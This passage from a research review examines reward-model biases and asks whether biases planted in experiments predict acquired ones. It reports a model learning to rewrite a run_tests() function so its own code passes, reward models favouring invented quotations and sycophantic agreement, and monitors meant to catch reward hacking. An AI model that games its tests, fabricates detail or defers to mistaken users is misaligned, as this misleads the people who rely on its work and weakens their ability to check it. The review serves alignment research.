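| Uncertainty | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 9.4 to 30.6 points | −3.6 to 1.8 points |
| Position | Standard deviation of accuracy across four positions, in mathematics | 7.6 to 27.7 points | 4.3 to 16.0 points |

After the correction for uncertainty, the Skywork Qwen 8B model scored hedged answers above direct ones more often, especially when it had failed to rank the correct answer highest. Before the correction, it scored the direct version of an answer higher about 99% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, whether or not it had ranked the correct answer highest. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 70% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer highest and 50% of the time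 when it hadn't. The reward model evidently contained some information about its own reliability that the bias had hidden.

Position bias fits the category less well. Most of the improvement came from the DeBERTa model, where the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For two of the Skywork models, the correction made no significant difference in any of the four multiple-choice tests. Removing a bias can also leave a model with little ability to pick the correct answer. Without its length bias, the DeBERTa model did so less than half the time, with or without padding.

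In a related test, the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label predicted the model's accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. The Llama model's preference for confident answers apparently contained useful information, which the correction removed along with the bias.

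Nadaf found that in two other reward models, the size of an internal component's direct contribution to the score didn't predict how much the score changed when he replaced that component's output (average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). This result concerns components in earlier layers, so it doesn't undermine a correction made just before the score. But it is a reason to test what a correction does instead of inferring it from a linear decomposition of the score.

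### Sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style

The correction failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The range for the four newer models was 24% to 58%, so recent training hadn't solved the problem.

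Removing the direction for agreement also removed helpful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced the Skywork Qwen 8B model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. On mathematics, the correction raised the Allen AI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

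A further test suggests why. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the reward models' internal vectors to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. Its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored at least 0.99 for length on the four newer models. The vectors seem to represent agreement much more clearly than whether the agreement is justified, so one direction can't separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement.

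The other resistant bias is sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable a text was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of Llama-2-7B-chat, the correlation was +0.16 for the DeBERTa reward model and −0.21 for the Skywork Llama reward model.

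This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other biases because nobody held quality fixed. Text typical of a good language model may score higher because the text is better. Several of the negative correlations were for old or very small language models, which fits that explanation, but text typical of Gemma-2-9B also scored lower with some reward models. Rewriting the same content in the styles of different models would be a stronger test.

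### Preferences that an automated search found

All these studies began with features researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead ran their automated search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (the Skywork Llama model in the table above), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

The strangest result was a bias toward triple spaces between words. On a batch of prompts about political opinions, tripling the spaces raised the score by 0.41 points on average, while the judge model chose the spaced version only 3% of the time. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then tested 240 prompts on each of their 20 topics. The bias appeared on most, but not all, of the topics where users wanted conversational text. Almost none of the original answers contained triple spaces, so a policy might never learn to produce them during training.

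The search also found that, on questions about invented events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short quotation from a named official. The examples make this result hard to interpret. In one, the original answer says only that it can't provide information about newspaper articles, and the rewrite adds a made-up quotation from an editor. This turns a refusal into something closer to an answer, so the higher score could come from the false detail or from the attempt to answer.

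In a follow-up test, the researchers told the rewriting models to add subtly false details without changing whether the answer refused or complied. The reward model's score still rose by 2.52 points on average, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of that size means a 93% chance of being preferred. The judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. This is good evidence that the reward model favours invented detail, at least on questions about things that never happened.

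The reward model's formatting preferences depended on the question. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, it favoured only bold text among seven formatting features. On 64 prompts that asked how to do an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists. Such questions are often best answered in steps, so part of that preference may be justified. An audit that used only the broad mixture would have missed the preference for lists.

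The 17 final candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and ten of them held up on fresh prompts. The candidates included ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence. A researcher planting typical biases would be unlikely to choose most of these.

### Correlated features and partly justified preferences

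Features that reward models favour also tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues identify sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be tied to length. Such ties allow one bias to grow when developers correct another. Even in the simple uncertainty test, the hedging phrase adds seven words, so a preference for the direct answer could partly be a preference for the shorter one.

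Length also correlates with quality itself. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of rubric scoring in which criteria for things an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but length had no such relationship with criteria for things an answer should leave out. Adding a warning to a medical answer makes it longer, but the answer deserves a higher score only if the warning is necessary.

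A reward model's bias toward a feature is the difference between the weight it gives the feature and the weight the feature deserves, and both weights can change with the question. Suppose another 100 words of detail are worth 0.3 points on a how-to question and nothing on a yes-or-no question, but the reward model adds 0.5 points on both. The excess is 0.2 points on the first and 0.5 on the second. Subtracting 0.5 everywhere corrects the yes-or-no scores but undervalues detail by 0.3 points on how-to questions. Subtracting 0.2 everywhere corrects the how-to scores but leaves a 0.3-point bonus for padding on yes-or-no questions.

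The same reward model can reverse its preference between subjects. Given two versions of a wrong answer, the Allen AI model in Fein and colleagues' study preferred the hedged one 62.6% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 5.6% in mathematics. Averaging the two would give a moderate bias against hedging, which would be inaccurate for both subjects.

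## How well planted biases stand in for acquired ones

Researchers plant biases to learn about acquired ones, so they need a reason to expect the same results from both. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. A policy responds to the scores it receives, not to where they came from.
2. An acquired bias amounts to a feature that earns extra score.
3. The planted feature matches the acquired one in everything that governs how a policy exploits it. This includes how common the feature is at the start, how much score it adds, how it relates to quality, how easily the policy can produce it, and how the bonus changes with the prompt.

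If all three hold, findings about the planted bias also hold for the acquired one.

### Training depends only on the scores

The optimal policy depends only on the starting model, the scores and the KL coefficient, not on how the scores came about. PPO and GRPO also use only the scores from the reward model. If two reward models gave every answer the same score, training with the same random seed would produce the same policy, even if one had learned its bias from tired annotators and the other from a script. The scores don't have to be identical, since a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt cancels.

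But the two reward models have to agree on every answer the policy might write, and researchers can only check a sample. The robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head had a reward model that agreed with the true reward on 97.6% of test comparisons.

A bias's origin can also matter indirectly, through the starting model. Developers may fine-tune that model on replies from the same kinds of people or language models that later supply the preference data. If those sources favor lists, the starting model will already write many lists before the reward model begins to reward them. A planted phrase may start out much rarer, so experimenters who use it to stand in for an acquired bias have to match the starting frequency as well as the scores.

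### Methods that inspect the model or its data

The premise doesn't cover methods that inspect a reward model's weights or training data. CHERRL adds its bonus outside the clean judge, so no inspection of that judge could find the bias. Teaching a bias through altered comparisons leaves traces in the weights and the data, but those traces may depend on how the experimenters taught it.

Most of the evidence on how well planted biases stand in for acquired ones comes from policies rather than reward models. Researchers use *model organisms*, models with a deliberately implanted behaviour, to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of these models. They gave each model and its original version the same ordinary web text and averaged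 the difference in activations over the first five tokens. The average pointed to the subject of the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An automated investigator with this information identified the broad subject more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

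Minder and colleagues suspect this is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model learns to favour that subject all the time. When they removed the average difference, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

*Diff Mining* needs only the model's output scores for each possible next token, and it still found relevant words when two thirds of the training text was unrelated. But some of what it finds comes from the planting method. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one cluster of words consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the synthetic training documents, a trace that ordinary preference data wouldn't leave.

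These studies don't show whether the training recipe matters when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They taught each quirk with seven training recipes, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates for each quirk were within 6 percentage points of a reference model's.

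One of the four tools tested for reading activations was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With its help, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models trained with the most realistic recipe, which altered part of the preference data in the model's original DPO training.

Szablewski and colleagues found no simple rule for which recipes make a quirk easy to read, because the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues proposed, clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, because shuffling the order of the baking data barely changed the results.

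Part of the explanation may be that training damages the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Two of them each expressed the false baking facts about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. A logit lens, which translates activations into words, found words related to the quirk more often in the model that answered normally. Across the 19 models, the lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The models have only three quirks between them, so differences between the quirks could explain some of this correlation.

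The same researchers took 80 models from another collection, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them with DPO from the same starting model. The released versions, which were trained on example answers, kept 85.7% of the starting model's chat quality. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means indistinguishable from the starting model's. DPO significantly improved both. Results from the logit lens also improved most on the models that had gained the most in knowledge and chat quality.

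They also taught Llama-3.1-8B three biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions that showed their bias often enough to pass a threshold. The table gives two of the correlations between how well a version kept its abilities and how many relevant words a variant of the logit lens found.

| Planted bias | Ability measured | Correlation with relevant words |
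|---|---|---|
| Race and dosage | Medical accuracy | +0.49 |
| Gender and diagnosis | Chat quality | −0.40 |

Since the signs differ, researchers can't assume that a damaged model makes every bias harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace also stress that these results are correlational.

All these experiments were on policies, not reward models. Reward models may well behave similarly, since developers build them from the same kinds of language model, but this hasn't been shown by these experiments and needs testing. If they do, a bias toward bold text or lists taught by mixing a small share of biased pairs into ordinary comparisons, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, should be harder to read from the model than a bias taught through planted pairs alone.

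Researchers who plant a bias can also train a second reward model without it for comparison. A developer looking for an acquired bias usually can't, because the model learned both its skills and its biases from the same training data. Szablewski and colleagues found that the tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with its original version, so tests that use a comparison model will probably overstate how well a tool would find an acquired bias.

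### When one feature and one bonus are not enough

Any error can be written as $r + \alpha b$, so the second premise is useful only if the feature can be described briefly and earns about the same bonus wherever it appears. But in the acquired biases measured so far, the bonus often changes with the subject and can even become a penalty.

The average bonus can then poorly predict what a policy will do. Suppose a feature is unrelated to quality and appears in 2% of the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table compares a bonus that is the same on every prompt with one that has the same average but differs between two halves of the prompts.

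| Average bonus | Final share, same bonus everywhere | Bonuses on the two halves | Final share, split bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | +0.5 and −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.4 and 0 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.0 and 0 | 51% |

Measuring an acquired bias and planting its average over prompts could therefore produce too much exploitation or too little. In the first row, the average suggests no bias, yet the feature ends up in more than three quarters of the answers to half of the prompts.

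Experimenters can fix this by replacing the constant $\alpha$ with a bonus $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the prompt. In CHERRL's main experiments, every planted feature earned 0.5 points on every prompt. But a second language model already determined which answers got the bonus, so making the bonus depend on the prompt's subject would require little more than changing that model's instructions.

Preferences that are partly justified, such as a preference for longer answers, are harder to imitate with a planted bias. Adding a length bonus to a clean reward works only if the clean reward already gives useful detail the right amount of credit, and a language-model judge may not do that. Written solutions to arithmetic problems would be a good test case, because the first few steps of working make a correct answer more likely, further padding doesn't, and a program can check the result.

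It's also unclear whether a short list of features can account for most of a reward model's error. The gains from retraining in *RewardExplainer* offer some evidence that it can, but a result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests otherwise. That paper presents Dynalize, a method that finds what a policy is exploiting during training and adds penalties for it. The researchers collected a list of exploits, with answers that showed them, and trained a new reward model to resist them. When they optimised a policy against the new model, the policy's score on an outside benchmark still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different from those on the first list.

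One would expect this if a reward model has many biases and each policy finds only some of them. But the retraining could also have created new biases, or shifted optimisation to features correlated with the corrected ones, as Lamparth and colleagues describe. In each case, an experiment with one planted bias would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run in CHERRL and left combinations for later work.

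### Properties that planted designs control

The third premise requires a match on five properties, and no design so far sets all five. The table compares four designs from earlier sections. "Open" means the experimenters neither set the property nor made it part of the test.

| Design | Starting frequency | Strength | Link with quality | Ease of production | Change with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
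| Wang and colleagues' bonus in CHERRL | Open | Set | Measured | Measured | None |
| Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs for bold text and lists | Open | Set through the number of pairs, then measured as a preference rate | Open | Open | Open |
| The phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones | Raised by fine-tuning | Set through the split | Set in the comparisons | Open | One kind of prompt |
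| Egashira and colleagues' faulty arithmetic checker | Open | Set at full reward | Open | Varied, from a word to a range of lengths | None |

The difference in starting frequency is probably the easiest to remove. Experimenters can fine-tune the starting model on answers that contain the feature at a chosen rate, as in the agreeing-phrase experiment, and then count how often the feature appears. If the starting frequencies still differ, differences in onset are hard to explain.

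The link between a feature and answer quality is harder to set, and planted biases may differ from acquired ones in this link. Early in training, the feature was more common among successful answers than unsuccessful ones in only two of CHERRL's six hacked runs. When a reward model acquires a bias from a correlation in preference data, the feature should usually be more common among successful answers, because the bias came from answers that raters preferred. If features linked to quality spread sooner, CHERRL's onsets may be later than those for typical acquired biases of the same strength.

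The kinds of bias planted in CHERRL reflect what people have seen in practice. Wang and colleagues took their four types from an existing classification of judges' biases, and they cite reports of self-praise and flattering tone in real training runs. But they didn't measure how strongly an ordinary judge favours self-praise and then set $\alpha$ to the same value.

A sixth property to add to the list is whether the feature has an upper limit. CHERRL's features are either present or absent, so exploitation stops growing once every answer has the feature, whereas length can keep growing. We can compare a half-point bonus on a feature that starts in 2% of answers with a bonus of 0.1 points per standard deviation of length, where length is normally distributed.

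| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of answers with the feature | Rise in average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 1 standard deviation |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 2 standard deviations |
| 0.025 | Nearly 100% | 4 standard deviations |

A planted phrase could match a length bias at one setting of $\beta$ without helping researchers predict what happens when optimisation gets stronger. Real answers have a maximum length, but a policy can do a lot of damage before reaching it.

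### Planted phrases and real sycophancy

Sycophancy is the hardest case for the argument, because a planted bias can resemble sycophancy but test something else. In the agreeing-phrase experiment, for example, the phrase was true, whereas real sycophancy includes telling users they are right when they are wrong.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separate three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim, *genuine agreement* means repeating a true one, and *sycophantic praise* means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. They wrote prompts in which a user makes a true or false claim about simple arithmetic or one of eight sets of facts, and added praise to some of the responses. They kept only questions the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that a wrong answer would show deference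 rather than ignorance.

The direction for each behaviour at each layer was the model's average activation over examples that showed the behaviour minus its average over examples that didn't. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

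The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations while it was writing. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims, but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. The other two directions were similarly selective, and two smaller models showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that one of these behaviours can change in a chat model without the others changing, at least on simple questions that the model can answer correctly.

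By this classification, "Great question!" is praise and "Yes, you are right." in the agreeing-phrase experiment is genuine agreement, so neither is sycophantic agreement. CHERRL's self-praise bias fits none of these categories, because the policy compliments its own answer. A method that removes any of these planted biases could leave deference to mistaken users unchanged.

Deference could also be harder to remove than a bias toward a fixed phrase. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for a phrase wherever it appears, subtracting 0.5 points from every answer that contains the phrase corrects the error exactly. Now suppose that agreeing with a user deserves 1 point if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong, but the reward model gives 1 point in both cases. If users are right 70% of the time, the average excess is 0.6 points. Subtracting that from every agreeing answer still leaves 0.4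 points for agreeing with a mistaken user. Subtracting a full point removes the reward for false agreement, but also all the credit for agreeing with users who are right.

Fein and colleagues' correction for sycophancy failed in this way, apparently because the reward models did not represent well whether the user was right. But Vennemeyer and colleagues separated justified from unjustified agreement almost perfectly in the middle layers of their chat model, with scores above 0.97. Much of this gap may come from the questions, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple ones that the model could demonstrably answer. Training a language model to produce reward scores might also weaken the distinction. Running both tests on a reward model and the chat model it came from would help distinguish these explanations.

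A method could therefore plausibly remove a planted phrase easily but fail on acquired sycophancy. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tried to remove both biases from the same reward model.

The problem seems to be the phrase rather than planting itself, because researchers can plant deference too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator chat with them. The investigator reliably identified flattery, but it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. When it also had summaries of longer conversations from another auditing program, it identified deference in 41 of 64. Both behaviours were planted, so deference was harder to identify because of the behaviour itself or how it showed in conversation, not because it arose naturally. The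 training method also mattered. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. The researchers did not match the strength of the behaviour between training methods, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison by Szablewski and colleagues.

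Experimenters could plant deference in a reward model by taking arithmetic problems in which the user is mistaken and labeling the answer that agrees with the user as the better one. They could leave the labels unchanged where the user is right. The reward model would have to learn a preference that can't be identified from any single phrase, and a program could still check whether an answer is wrong.

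### Hacking that emerges without instruction

Another objection concerns how much researchers encourage the policy to exploit its reward. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post that presents a test environment for reward hacking, notes that many earlier studies told a model to do this or trained it on examples. In practice, models often start exploiting rewards without either, so the team wanted the behaviour to emerge from training itself.

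The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the website LeetCode. In the prompt, they mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function with its own version. Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, only 0.09% of the time. In every training run, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, about 79% of the trained models' solutions passed only the models' own tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. The researchers changed the function's name for this evaluation, so the models hadn't just memorised the name.

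This objection is a good reason to avoid instructions and demonstrations, but not to avoid planted biases in general. The researchers built the loophole themselves, but the model learned on its own to exploit it. CHERRL works the same way, because nobody tells the policy which feature earns the bonus. The objection applies much more to the model trained on 52 fictional biases, which learned from documents that described them and from answers that exploited them.

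The same experiments suggest that artificial errors can affect training differently from real ones. The researchers tested monitors that flagged reward hacking during training so that flagged answers would lose reward. To imitate an imperfect monitor, they flipped 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts at random. Models trained with this 90% accurate monitor still hacked 15% of the time on average, and one of three runs learned to exploit the loophole. A real monitor that read the model's activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three runs learned to exploit the loophole, and the final hacking rate was 0%. With only three runs each, the size of the difference is uncertain, but equally common mistakes need not have the same effect. A planted bias that matches an acquired one on a single summary number could therefore still be a poor stand-in for it.

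### What control makes possible

Researchers who plant biases can reply that control lets them separate causes. Wang and colleagues make this case for CHERRL, where they can change one bonus and keep everything else fixed. If the feature it rewards spreads only in the run with the bonus, the bonus caused the spread. An ordinary run doesn't allow this comparison, because several biases act at once and nobody can precisely remove one of them.

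Planting biases provides a known list for checking a detection method, which acquired biases lack. But the true reward is sometimes available even when the biases are acquired. On problems with exact answers, a program can measure the damage from an acquired bias as easily as from a planted one. Human judgments of counterfactual pairs can also show whether a particular preference is excessive, though these judgments are noisier.

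The evidence against relying on planted behaviours also supports this reply. Szablewski and colleagues could show that the training recipe changes how readable a quirk is only because they had chosen the quirks and could equalise their strength. Nobody could run that comparison on flaws that arose by accident. They advise testing each tool on several recipes instead of one, which also makes sense for reward models.

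However, researchers can control only the properties they think of. An experiment can show beyond doubt that a half-point bonus for "feel free" makes the phrase spread, but the result may reveal little about a preference for invented detail that appears only on some questions. Researchers need to compare planted and acquired biases directly to find out how far such results carry over.

### A matched comparison of the two biases

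Such a comparison could start from a measured acquired bias, such as a reward model's preference for lists. Researchers would proceed in four steps:

1. **Measure the acquired bias.** Use counterfactual pairs to find the average bonus for a list, how much it varies between answers, and how it changes with the type of question. Count how often the starting model writes lists, check whether its better answers contain more of them, and test how reliably it can write one when told to.
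2. **Build the planted version.** Correct the preference for lists in a copy of the reward model, then add a bonus for lists with the same measured properties.
3. **Optimise against both.** Train the same starting model on each reward with the same algorithm, KL coefficient and prompts, using several random seeds. Also train on the corrected copy without the bonus, to see what the correction itself changed.
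4. **Compare the results.** Record when lists begin to spread, how fast they spread, and how much true reward the policies lose.

A reward model with a planted bias must score some responses differently from the one with the acquired bias. If every score matched, training would give the same result and researchers would learn nothing. They need to find out whether matching a few properties is enough for the planted bias to stand in for the acquired one.

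CHERRL defines onset by the gap between proxy and clean reward, which won't work here because an acquired bias has no exact clean reward. The share of answers that contain a list is a better measure for both the planted and acquired versions. To measure the loss of true reward, researchers could use problems with exact answers or ask people to compare answers without knowing which policy wrote each one.

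A single run on each reward would not be enough. If onset varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 15 steps, detecting a 20-step difference in average onset 80% of the time would take about ten runs per reward. Because a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the two biases behave alike, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept and run enough seeds to rule out anything larger.

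If the results differ, further planted versions can help explain why. One version might have the right average bonus but no variation between questions, while another might start from a model that writes fewer lists. The version whose results differ most from those of the acquired bias would show which property matters most. Researchers should also use at least two starting models, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend for testing corrections, because a match on one could be a coincidence.

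Methods that inspect reward models need an extra comparison. Researchers could run the same detection and removal methods on the planted and acquired versions of a bias, but for this comparison they would have to plant the bias through training data, preferably with several training recipes.

None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. A brief search found no other study that does, though it could easily have missed one. A first version could use best-of-n selection, which requires no training. If the two rewards select answers with lists at different rates from the same 64 answers per prompt, the planted bias already fails to match the acquired one.
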